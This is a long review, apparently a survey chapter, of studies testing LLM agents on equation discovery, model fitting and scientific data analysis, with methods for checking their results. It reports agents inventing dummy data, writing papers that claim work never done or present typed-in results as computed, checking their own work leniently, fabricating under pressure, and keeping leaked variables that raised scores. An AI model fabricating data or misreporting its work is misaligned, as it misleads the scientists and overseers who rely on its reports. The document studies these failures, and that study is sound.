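| True law | Law chosen by the system | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate levels off as the substrate concentration rises | The true law | 0.002 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | The true law multiplied by three extra factors | 0.033 |
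| Rate follows a power of the concentration and never levels off | A law that levels off | 0.115 |

The second result passes, although its extra factors represent effects of a second substrate, the product and acidity that the simulated reaction didn't have. A chemist might go on to study them. In the third, the system chose

rate = kE C^n / (K^n + C^n)

where E is the amount of enzyme and C the substrate concentration. When C is far below K, this becomes a power law, so the two laws are hard to tell apart at low concentrations. The method Murphy used for comparison, which relies on symbolic regression, found a nearly correct power law here, with an error of 0.018. It did much worse than Murphy's system on the second reaction, with an error of 0.750.

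The system also started with a list of nine standard mechanisms, and nine of the benchmark's 57 reactions follow standard mechanisms. If the two sets of mechanisms are the same, the system only had to select the right law for those nine reactions rather than discover it.

### Equation-discovery benchmarks

The most widely used test of this kind is LLM-SRBench, the set of 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science mentioned in the section on retrieval. According to *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), older benchmarks used well-known equations that a language model may have memorized. Some LLM-SRBench problems are therefore known equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms. Others, as *RISR* (2026) explains, combine known terms with invented ones. The invented terms make recall harder, but many of the answers aren't physical models, because some of their terms don't correspond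 to any real process.

Even the best methods in the original tests recovered only a minority of the equations exactly, according to Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) in *Think like a Scientist*. Numerical accuracy has improved a great deal since. The table shows the percentage of the synthetic problems that each method solved to within 1%. The first row comes from *L2G-SR* (2026) and the others from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*.

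| Method | Materials | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR, with a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 60.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 | – |
| PySR, without a language model | 53.3 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| LLM-SR, with a large language model (Qwen 480B) | 80.0 | 36.1 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 41.1 |
| SR-Scientist, an agent | 74.7 | 81.5 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
| Li and colleagues' agent, October 2026 | 92.0 | 72.2 | 58.3 | 88.6 | 79.1 |

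Progress in physics is recent. *InsightSR* (August 2026) reports 92% accuracy in materials science but only 41% in physics. The latest score, the new agent's 79.1%, is conservative because it requires every test point to be within 1%. The published results for PySR, the larger LLM-SR and SR-Scientist exclude the worst 5% of points in each problem. Scored the same way, the new agent reaches 96.1%.

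Much of this success comes from software other than the language model. Li and colleagues gave their agent a library of 33 analysis tools. Running these in a fixed order without a language model scored 77.5%. Letting an untrained language model choose among the tools lowered the score to 66.7%, and training that model raised it to 79.1%. Without any tools, the same language model solved none of the problems. The tools were also developed on these same problems, with another language model writing new ones whenever an attempt failed. On 240 problems based on physics textbook equations that were not used to develop the tools, the agent scored 63.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method.

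A numerical match within 1% doesn't show that the equation is right. For x between 0 and 1, the polynomial x − x³/6 stays within 1% of sin x, so it would pass a test confined to that range, but at x = 2 it is off by 27%. Li and colleagues also tested their equations on shifted input ranges, where the score was 85.3%. That suggests many of the equations are right or nearly so, although they attribute the rise over the original range partly to the shifted ranges having fewer values near zero, where it is hard to keep relative error small.

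Scores for finding the right equation are much lower. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) reports that every method it compares recovered the correct form in fewer than 10% of cases. Those methods were different from the October agent, so the gap between 79% and single digits overstates the difference between fitting and finding the right form. The judging is also less certain, because a language model can accept a wrong form or reject a correct one. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) describes how the original benchmark replaced the constants in each equation with placeholders and had GPT-4o decide whether the two forms matched.

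### When the answer key is wrong

A known answer is useful only if it is correct and the grader accepts correct responses. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks of physics questions. Of 308 errors they traced, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from graders that rejected correct answers, and only 19 from the language model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, an equal value.

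Corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a test of condensed matter theory.

The 19 in 308 shouldn't be read as the share of a language model's wrong answers that are its own fault, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. A faulty reference answer causes every attempt to be marked wrong, whereas a model that errs occasionally will usually get at least one attempt right, and the question won't be reviewed. This selection also misses wrong answers that the grader accepted. The corrected scores leave out many of the faulty questions, so they cover a different set of questions from the original scores.

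These benchmarks ask questions with a single final answer and don't involve fitting data, but similar faults can affect the tests in this section. In some of SciExplorer's wave experiments, the agent found a correct 100 × 100 matrix describing the system but had no way to submit it, so Nägele and Marquardt scored those attempts as zero. Frochte and Schmidt avoided a related problem by accepting any model that met their criteria. The accepted drive-train models had at least eight different arrangements of components, and most would have been rejected if only the original arrangement had counted as correct.

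Some errors that remained after Ansari and colleagues' corrections would also matter in fitting. In one problem, three of four attempts took a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. An agent that looks up its equations could make the same mistake.

### What the simulations leave out

Nearly all these experiments, like the synthetic mirror curves in the previous section, used data generated from equations that the agent could write down itself, so they can't show how an agent behaves when every candidate model is somewhat wrong. The magnet was the only real device in the group.

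The noise was also simpler than in a laboratory. Frochte and Schmidt added independent Gaussian noise and told the agents its exact size, which made the comparison with √2 possible. An experimenter often has only a rough estimate of the noise, and real errors can drift or affect neighbouring points together. With such data, an agent whose residuals are too large would sometimes be right to blame the noise figure, as agents wrongly did in some of the 39 poor fits.

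SciExplorer could start a simulated system from almost any state and repeat the experiment freely. A laboratory might allow only a few measurements, from whatever states the apparatus can produce. The simulated data were also clean, whereas real data files can have mislabelled units, missing notes or traces of the detector's response.

None of the experiments tested how well agents find equations in the literature. Murphy's agents had no internet access. The agents in the Modelica study did, but they never searched for the publications that the drive train and the magnet were based on. Errors in finding or copying an equation would therefore add to the failures counted here.

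Separate measurements of a real device can provide some of the known answers, as weighed ingredients do for powder mixtures. The magnet's builder had weighed its moving parts and measured its pole radii, so the fitted masses and radii could be compared with those measurements even though no complete reference model existed.

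## Audits and repeated runs of agents doing data analysis

Researchers have audited hundreds of analyses done by agents in particle physics, medicine, astronomy, finance and other fields. Few of these analyses involved fitting a physical model, but most required the agent to read data files, write code and report its findings, as fitting does. The samples are much larger than the handful of laboratory cases described earlier. Several groups also ran the same task many times, which shows how much the answers vary between runs.

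### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had an agent prepare a measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into two photons, using public data from the ATLAS detector at CERN. They divided the work into three stages, ran the agent on each stage 219 times using the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared every output with a reference solution. The agent succeeded in 58% of runs at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background, and 74% at sorting collisions into categories.

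| Cause of failure | Preparing data | Separating signal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All event weights zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Made-up data | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Code that misread the task | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Missing intermediate file | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Faulty function call | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Wrong variable name | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 93 | 25 | 57 |

The faults in the first three rows account for 92 of the 175 failures, and code with any of them can finish without an error message. Each simulated collision has a weight that sets how many real collisions it represents, so the analysis predicts no signal if every weight is zero. The agent created dummy data in 23 runs. The physicists could detect this because they had the right output to compare with, which a scientist analysing a new measurement would not have.

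Gendreau-Distler and colleagues scored each stage separately, so a failure in one didn't affect the next. If failures were independent, a run that had to complete all three stages would succeed only 38% of the time. But an output had to match the reference exactly, so a defensible alternative could count as a failure. A language model sorted the failures into categories. The original instructions also left the agent to work out where some files were. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the kinds of error are more informative than the rates. *Development of an LLM-Based System for Automatic Code Generation from HEP Publications* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for open-weight models, which sometimes reproduced the baseline code for another Higgs analysis but varied from run to run.

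Code can also contain errors that don't change the main result. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo an analysis, published by others, of eyesight after treatment for a retinal disease. The agent wrote its own statistical plan in nine runs and received one in another nine.

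Without a supplied plan, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. At least six of them did so because they used a strict inequality, which excluded cases exactly on a cutoff. The main result was a hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster eyes with better starting vision reached good vision. Five of the seven runs gave it as 1.075 per letter on the eye chart. This equals 1.44 per five letters, close enough to the published value of 1.434 that a reader could not tell from the ratio that 184 eyes were missing.

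When the agent was given a plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. But the agent often made a new error, including the number of injections in the model when the plan excluded it. Four runs reported a hazard ratio of about 1.43, and the other four reported 1.22 to 1.26. One of those four had also split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised its concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked like the best one.

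The published analysis was also flawed, because it did not account for eyes that belonged to the same patient and several of its variables violated an assumption of the method. The agent reproduced these faults in its runs, and it did not test the assumption in any of them until the researchers asked for diagnostics. Its analysis could therefore agree with the published one and still be incorrect, as with the expert fits of mirrors.

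*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026), an astrophysics study, comes closer to fitting a physical model. It tested CMBAgent, an agent program for cosmology, on 14 calculations with CAMB, standard software for predicting patterns in the cosmic microwave background. The agent averaged 0.85 out of 1 with CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. In about 47% of the runs without documentation, the code ran and had mostly correct inputs but produced the wrong curve. Even with the documentation, the agent omitted a single option in most runs on one task and got an amplitude wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

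A plot of that curve could still look right, because its shape was plausible and the axis would rescale to fit the numbers. In a fit, an adjustable scale parameter could absorb the factor completely, much as the Hall–Petch constant absorbed the mislabelled unit. The error would then appear only in the fitted scale, which analysts often ignore.

Errors about what the data mean are just as hard to see. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience data, reports that agents failed by misunderstanding what a variable represented or choosing an unsuitable way to process it, and rarely through simple execution errors. Their mistakes often differed from one run to the next. An agent fitting a decay curve could make a similar mistake by reading a column of bin edges as bin centres, which would leave γ unchanged but shift the fitted starting brightness by about 3%.

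### Why leaked data raise scores

Leakage occurs when information a model should not have gets into its training or selection. For example, a model that predicts a hospital patient's outcome might use a test that doctors order only after the outcome is known. Its predictions would look accurate on old records but fail on new patients.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (October 2026) summarised an audit of agents on 220 data-science tasks. Most solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, and neither stronger language models nor more elaborate agent programs prevented this. Solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. SnipVote's summaries are AI-generated and give no rate more precise than "most", so they are better evidence that failures are common than of how common they are.

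*LeakBench* (2026) helps explain the link with accuracy. It tested language-model agents and an ordinary optimiser with no language model on clinical prediction, and the pressure to raise a score favoured leaky variables in both. An agent that keeps whatever improves its score will therefore tend to keep leaked information that improves it, even without intending to cheat.

Testing a physical model on the data used to fit it makes the fit look better than it is, by an amount that depends on how much freedom the agent has. When an analyst fits the decay curve's three parameters to 100 bins, the expected chi-squared is 0.97 per bin on those bins and about 1.03 on a fresh measurement, a difference of only about 6%. The danger grows when the agent also chooses the equation. If it tries 200 independent useless terms and uses the test data to help choose among them, the best one will typically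 lower chi-squared by eight or nine, and the test will seem to confirm a process that doesn't exist.

A known noise level can expose leakage. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which researchers randomly corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset. With 20% corrupted, even a perfect method should score only about 80% on the test data, so a much higher score would be suspicious, just as a chi-squared far below its expected value is. The researchers did not find such leakage in The AI Scientist v2, one of the systems they tested. But they found that agents had evaluated their methods on part of the dataset or on new synthetic data, and some of the resulting papers did not disclose this.

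*DSAEval* (2026) classed 35.3% of recorded failures, about 2,931 cases, as errors in methodological or statistical reasoning. Because this is a share of failures, it doesn't give the probability that an analysis is wrong.

### Papers that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit of agents' written conclusions, which covered open problems in computational science. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One was to replace an ad hoc part of a formula for the forces between atoms with something physically principled. Nine agents received each original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit.

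The scientists' requirements fell into three groups. A paper had to have integrity, meaning that its claims matched the records of the work. It had to be complete, with all the required files. And it had to meet the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up. The agents knew all the requirements in advance. None of the 135 papers met all of them, and 114 failed on integrity. Papers could fail in several ways:

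| Integrity problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| Description and code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Claims of work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Typed-in results presented as computed | 2 |

Many of the defects were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the same papers, includes one example that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. A more serious example describes a term in the model that the final simulation never applied. The equivalent in a curve-fitting report would be presenting a two-emitter model when the code had fitted one emitter.

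Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers to their sources. They labelled 211 reported results from a sample of the papers and found 53 without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something else. One paper gave a relative error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step had taken. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

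This is evidence against the common description of the failures as fabrication. The six remaining numbers had no source in the files, but an agent might have calculated some of them without saving the result. Misplaced numbers can still do as much damage as invented ones. For example, if an agent reports the decay rate from the two-emitter fit as the result of the one-emitter fit, the conclusion is wrong even though the value came from a real fit.

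Agents' checks on their own work often missed such problems. Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 papers and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, the agent had planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then checked for completeness against the script's list of runs, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. In 34 cases, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and either wrote up the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution, much as agents did in many of the 39 poor fits in the Modelica study.

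The rule that failed 114 papers was strict, because each paper faced about 18 checks and failing one was enough to fail the paper. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also among the language models that the nine agents used. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, twice as many passed. Even if the number of passes doubled across all 135 papers, 93 would still fail.

The figure probably overstates the risk for a single curve fit, because a follow-up paper can involve dozens of experiments and hundreds of numbers, any of which could be wrong. Claude Opus 5 solved every simulated device in the Modelica study, but none of its 15 papers here passed the integrity check. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that agents have more trouble keeping a long report accurate than fitting a well-defined model.

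### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A faulty calculation doesn't always end up in the report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses, including cases where the evidence is invalid and the agent should stop. Experts reviewed 60 decisions without knowing which agent had made them. In 32 cases the agent had carried on when it should have stopped, and 17 of the resulting reports contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute. Weighted to represent all the cases that called for stopping, the results show that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of reports, with an interval from 31 to 61%. Automatic scoring of the calculations alone gave the agents 17% accuracy on these cases, compared with 50% from the experts.

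The supernova task in Rawat and Flek's study shows the same problem in a physical fit. A supernova's apparent brightness depends on its true brightness and its distance. If the universe expanded half as fast, every supernova would be twice as far away, and making each one four times as luminous would leave the data unchanged. Supernovae alone therefore can't determine the expansion rate H₀, although they can constrain the share of dark energy. In all four completed runs, the agent estimated that share well, at about 0.722 against a reference of 0.720, but it also reported H₀ as a real measurement, with no caveat.

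Rawat and Flek say that the agent made H₀ a free parameter without authorisation, but the prompt they print explicitly asks for this. They also say that the reported range for H₀ reflects only the preset limits of 50 to 90. But the distances in the data file already depend on an assumed true brightness for the supernovae, so a direct fit could return a much narrower range that reflects this assumption. In either case, the range isn't a measurement of H₀, and a careful analyst would have said so. On another task, involving galaxies that bend light, the agent's ratio of predicted to observed stellar speeds was about 1.05, roughly four standard errors above the reference of 1.019, and the agent didn't mention the discrepancy.

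Some audits are designed to find failures, so their rates may not apply to routine analyses. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) put agents under pressure to complete tasks despite obstacles, and the agents fabricated or misrepresented something in 34.2% of 231 runs. The honest answer in such cases is to report failure, so the result is a useful warning for fits that won't converge but is little guide to routine ones. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the judge's instructions allow "only" 16 to 20 issues for runs with a single fatal bug or a similar limitation, so the judge is expected to list more for other runs. A judge with such a quota will find faults in almost any analysis. The same instructions describe an error worth looking for, in which an agent correctly calculates a plausible quantity that isn't the one requested. For example, an agent might report the total decay rate γ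 as the radiative rate γ_r.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Human experts also reach different answers from the same data. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. Later studies found similar disagreement in brain imaging, sociology and finance.

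*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) repeated the exercise with agents, which tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, including the one on referees. Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the language model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results, even after an AI judge had screened out obviously bad analyses. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the judge approved 86% of the reports, and the spread of results was comparable to that among human teams.

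A single analytical choice can account for most of the disagreement between agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both results can be correct, because dollar volume also rises with share prices. For each hypothesis, one choice explained up to 95% of the variance between agents.

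Repeating a run with the same language model can hide an analysis choice. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, while every agent running on Claude Opus used variance ratios, so runs with Opus alone would have shown no disagreement about the measure. Some options that human researchers consider never appeared in any run, so the spread among runs gives only a minimum for the uncertainty due to analysis choices. Agreement can also come from imitation, which made the agents' results converge when they saw the five highest-rated papers. Written AI reviews had hardly changed the spread before that.

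Physical models allow less of this kind of disagreement, because an equation defines γ more precisely than a question about "volume" defines its answer. But the agent still has to choose how to handle the data, and those choices can affect the result more than the noise does.

### A spread wider than the error bar

Suppose two runs analyse the decay curve from the first section, where the true γ is 0.200 per nanosecond and the true background is 5 counts per bin. These figures are for a typical dataset, ignoring chance scatter:

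1. The first run fits the background along with the other parameters. It reports γ = 0.200 ± 0.002.
2. The second run estimates the background by averaging the last ten bins, which is a common shortcut. The emitter still contributes about 3.4 counts to each of those bins, so the run sets the background at 8.4.
3. With the background fixed there, the curve has to fall faster to match the data. The best fit is γ = 0.207 ± 0.002.
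4. The second fit has a chi-squared of about 111, where 98 ± 14 would be normal, so it passes.

The two results differ by 0.007, more than three times either error bar. Neither error bar includes the effect of analysing the data differently. If ten runs split evenly between the two methods, the standard deviation of their results would be 0.0037, nearly twice the error bar of one run, and their average, 0.2035, would be wrong. The remedy is to find the analysis choice that separates the two groups and decide which method is right.

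Rawat and Flek found a far wider spread when CMBAgent estimated the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the speeds of the galaxy's stars and gas. A heavy, diffuse halo and a lighter, concentrated one can put similar amounts of mass within the region observed, so the data constrain the mass poorly. Across five runs, the estimates ranged from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 solar masses, a factor of about 800. The reference value was 10^11.97, with an uncertainty of 0.15 in the exponent, and no estimate came within five times that uncertainty. CMBAgent mentioned in one run that its contours were elongated, but it never warned that its values were unphysical.

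Weak data alone don't explain that range, because runs that used the same equations and prior and continued until the calculation converged would all give the same wide uncertainty. If their central values differ by a factor of hundreds, the runs must also have differed in their code or prior, or stopped before converging.

Some apparent disagreement between runs comes from notation. For the relation between planets' masses and sizes, three CMBAgent runs put the boundary between Neptune-like and Jupiter-like planets at 127, 118 and 203 Earth masses. A fourth reported a logarithm of 4.94, which Rawat and Flek describe as an inconsistent unit scale. If it is a natural logarithm, the boundary is 140 Earth masses, within one standard error of the reference value of 127 ± 17. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small language model, and at most five runs for each of these tasks, so its failure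 rates don't describe current agents.

### Measuring reliability

An average success rate combines several properties that matter separately to a user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, takes four of them from safety-critical engineering:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when conditions change, for instance when a data file has different column names.
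- **Predictability:** whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how serious the consequences are when it does fail.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability doesn't automatically improve reliability, so researchers need to measure the two separately. One existing measure of consistency is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all five of five attempts only 33% of the time, which matters to a laboratory that runs an agent on five samples and needs every result to be right.

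As with the repeated cavity analyses, the clinical runs could be consistent without being accurate, since several were missing the same 184 eyes. For physical fits, predictability may be the most valuable of the four measures, because a scientist can check a doubtful result if the agent flags it. CMBAgent did badly on this measure because it almost never flagged its own failures.

### Newer models

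The best evidence on newer models comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave every agent the same 15 problems. The table shows how each agent did on integrity.

| Language model | Individual checks passed | Papers that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 of 15 |
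| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 of 15 |

Within both the Claude Opus and the GPT series, the newest model did best. Opus 5.5 passed 90% of checks, up from 60% for Opus 5, which had passed fewer than Opus 4.8. The improvement from 6 to 11 papers between the two GPT models is less certain, because a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

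GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the others, which could have raised its score. Opus 5.5's regrading put the three groups of agents (OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and open-weight models) in the same order, but 30 papers are too few to confirm the ranking of individual models. Even GPT-6 Astra failed on integrity in four of its 15 papers, and only one of the papers that passed was also complete.

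## Methods for checking an agent's fit

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing the agent's work with a known answer, an expert's fit or the original code. A scientist with a new measurement usually has none of these, so the checks below work without them. They are listed in the order of the steps in an analysis, because an early error affects every later step.

### Sources

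The reader should first check that each cited paper exists and is the one the agent names. The company GPTZero checked citations at NeurIPS, a large AI conference (Fortune, 2026). Its software flagged any reference that it couldn't find or that only partly matched a real paper, and an employee then checked every flag by hand. Some references attributed real papers to authors who don't exist. Looking only for a similar title would miss these errors, so the reader should also compare the authors and year.

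The next step is to compare the paper's equation with the agent's code term by term, including the definition of every symbol. Errors can be missed in reading, so it also helps to run the code on a case for which the paper gives a result. This test would have immediately revealed the mislabelled unit in the Hall–Petch constants described earlier.

The reader should also check that the sample falls within the conditions the paper studied, and look for errata on the publisher's page, since an agent that copies the paper accurately can still reproduce a misprint. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas and tables, in published AI papers. It found an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. These figures may not apply to physics journals, but Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature*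 (2026) reports that agents are also finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. Constants taken from a standard database should therefore be checked against a second source.

In Kleidermacher and colleagues' workflow, the agent drafts a research plan, then checks it against the sources it cited and corrects any errors it finds. An agent that misreads a symbol may misread it again on the second pass, so a person should still check the source papers for the selected model and the next-best one.

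### Code

The table applies five tests of a forward model to the decay curve from the first section.

| Test | What to do | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Attach units to every quantity and require each exponent to be a pure number | exp(−t/γ), whose exponent has units of nanoseconds squared | A missing factor of two; a wrong unit label in the data file |
| Limiting cases | Set the second emitter's brightness to zero and compare with the one-emitter code | A background counted twice; a wrong sign | Errors that vanish in the limit |
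| Conservation laws | Add up the excitations lost as light and as heat, and compare with the number at the start | Energy or particles that appear from nowhere | A wrong split between light and heat |
| Numerical convergence | Halve the time step and recompute the curve | Integration that is too coarse | A wrong equation, solved accurately |
| Independent implementation | Have someone else code the model from the source paper, and compare the two at many parameter values | Slips in either program | Misreadings that both programs share |

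No single check in the table is enough. The factor missing from Kuhn's equation is a pure number, so the equation passes a dimensional check without it. The equation also passes the obvious limiting case, a very long chain, because the correct and incorrect versions both approach V₀. The faulty dark-energy code would probably have passed its natural limiting case, constant dark energy, where the integral that the agent left out makes no difference. Mudur and colleagues found that error by comparing the code with an existing implementation. A power balance revealed that the motor model created energy.

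Two programs need to agree more closely when the data are less noisy. If they differ by 1% in every bin of the decay curve, the expected chi-squared changes by at most about 1.7, which is too little to notice. A 5% difference can change it by 43. With a hundred times as many photons, even a 1% difference could add 170, so a tolerance that suits one dataset may be too loose for another.

Having a second agent write the independent program is convenient, but the two agents may make the same errors. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team entered a protein-design competition with separate agents for coordinating, executing and reviewing. The reviewing agent helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. The Modelica study also found a shared assumption among language models from four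 companies, which all joined the force readings with straight lines. It is safer to have a person write the independent program, or to use established software that predates the agent.

### Fit

The agent should repeat each fit from many random starting points and keep every solution that scores nearly as well as the best. If one start in five leads to the best optimum, five starts will all miss it about 33% of the time, and 20 starts about 1%. In Penkov and colleagues' mirror fits, this check found two solutions with opposite roughnesses. Repeating the fit can't reveal an error that affects every start, such as a wrong equation.

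**Residual plots.** Chi-squared doesn't depend on the order of the residuals, so it can miss patterns in them. A plot of each residual divided by its noise, in time order, shows these patterns. If 100 residuals are pure noise, the plot has about a 9% chance of containing ten in a row with the same sign, but only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of containing 20 in a row. A long run is strong evidence that something is wrong, though it doesn't identify the cause. Many agents in the Modelica study looked for such patterns and still didn't find the fault.

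**Profile likelihood.** To profile γ, the analyst fixes it at one value, lets the optimiser choose the best A and B, and records the result:

PL(γ) = min over A and B of [−2 ln L(γ, A, B)]

The analyst repeats this for values of γ on both sides of the best fit. With plenty of data, the 68% interval contains every γ at which the profile is within 1 of its minimum, and the 95% interval every γ at which it is within 3.84. For the decay curve, moving γ 0.002 from the best fit raises the profile by 1, and moving it 0.004 raises the profile by 4.

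The shape of the profile shows whether the data determine the parameter. The profile for the radiative rate γ_r is flat from 0 to 0.2 because the non-radiative rate makes up the difference. If the data limit a parameter only from above, as with Wieland and colleagues' synthetic-biology parameter, the profile rises on one side and levels off on the other. A sudden jump suggests that the optimiser got stuck. The profile assumes that the model is right, so a wrong model can still give a narrow profile. In the machine example from the section on good fits, the profile would be narrow but centred on the wrong efficiency.

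**Posterior predictive checks.** A posterior is the probability distribution of the parameters given the data and the model. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 sets of parameter values from it and simulates one dataset from each. If the model is adequate, the real data should look typical of the simulated datasets in any feature the analyst cares about.

For the decay curve, the total number of photons in the first two bins would be a good feature to check, because the detector's response affects those bins most. The simulations would give about 1,890, with a standard deviation of about 50. Suppose leftover detector response adds 100 photons to each of the two bins. After the fit adjusts, chi-squared rises by only about 16, to 113, which still passes. But the two-bin total is about three standard deviations above the prediction, higher than in nearly all the simulations. The check misses faults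 that don't affect the chosen feature. The analyst should choose the features beforehand, since at least one of 20 will probably look unusual by chance.

**Held-out data.** The most useful held-out data come from different conditions, such as another laser power or another day. Bins picked at random from the same trace share its instrumental faults, so a model that has fitted those faults will still predict the held-out bins well. In the Modelica study, a validation experiment with a smoother force showed far more clearly than the fitting data which models had the wrong mass. Held-out data can't distinguish models that predict the same output under every available condition. They also lose their value once the agent has used them to choose a model, so the software should prevent the agent from accessing them.

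### Two hundred simulated traces

Simulation can test the code, the optimiser, the error bars and the choice of model together. For the decay curve, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the truth. Here it is one emitter with A = 1,000, γ = 0.200 and B = 5.
2. Calculate the expected count in each of the 100 bins, and draw a random Poisson count around each. Do this 200 times to make 200 traces.
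3. Pass every trace through the agent's code unchanged, with the same cuts, starting points, candidates and score as for the real data.
4. Count how often one exponential wins, and how often the 68% interval for γ contains 0.200.
5. Repeat the exercise with two emitters as the truth.

If the error bars are right, the interval contains the true value in 68.3% of traces. For 200 traces, the expected count is about 137, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.683 × 0.317), or about 7.

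Suppose only 80 of the intervals, or 40%, contain the true value. That is more than eight standard deviations below the expected count, so chance can't explain it. The error bars might be too small. If the fitted values were unbiased, intervals about half as wide as they should be would contain the true value 40% of the time. Or the fitted values might be biased. Intervals of the right width would give the same count if the average fitted γ were about 0.2024, which is 1.2 standard errors from the true value.

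The 200 fitted values show whether the fit is biased or its error bars are the wrong size. Their average has an uncertainty of only 0.00014, so a bias of 0.0024 would be obvious. If the average is right, the spread of the values shows how large the error bars should have been. The table lists the results to expect from some faults in the code.

| Fault | Intervals containing 0.200 | Average γ | Spread of γ |
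|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136 ± 7 | 0.200 | Equal to the error bar |
| Code divides each count by the bin width and treats the result as a count | 83 ± 7 | 0.200 | 1.8 times the error bar |
| Code sets the background from the last ten bins | A handful | 0.207 | Larger than the error bar |
| exp(−t/γ) in both the simulation and the fit | 136 ± 7 | 0.200 | Equal to the error bar |

The fault in the second row would explain a count of 80. Dividing by 0.3 nanoseconds makes 17,000 photons look like 57,000, so the error bars shrink by a factor of √3.3. The improvement from adding a second emitter also looks 3.3 times as large, so the two-emitter model is chosen too often. A careful reader might have noticed this fault because the original fit's chi-squared would be about 320. The shortcut in the third row, described in the section on audits, is harder to notice on real data because it produces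 a chi-squared that looks normal.

A check with 200 traces can miss small faults. If the error bars were 20% too small, the count would fall to about 115, which is a clear signal. If they were only 10% too small, it would fall to about 126, which could also happen by chance.

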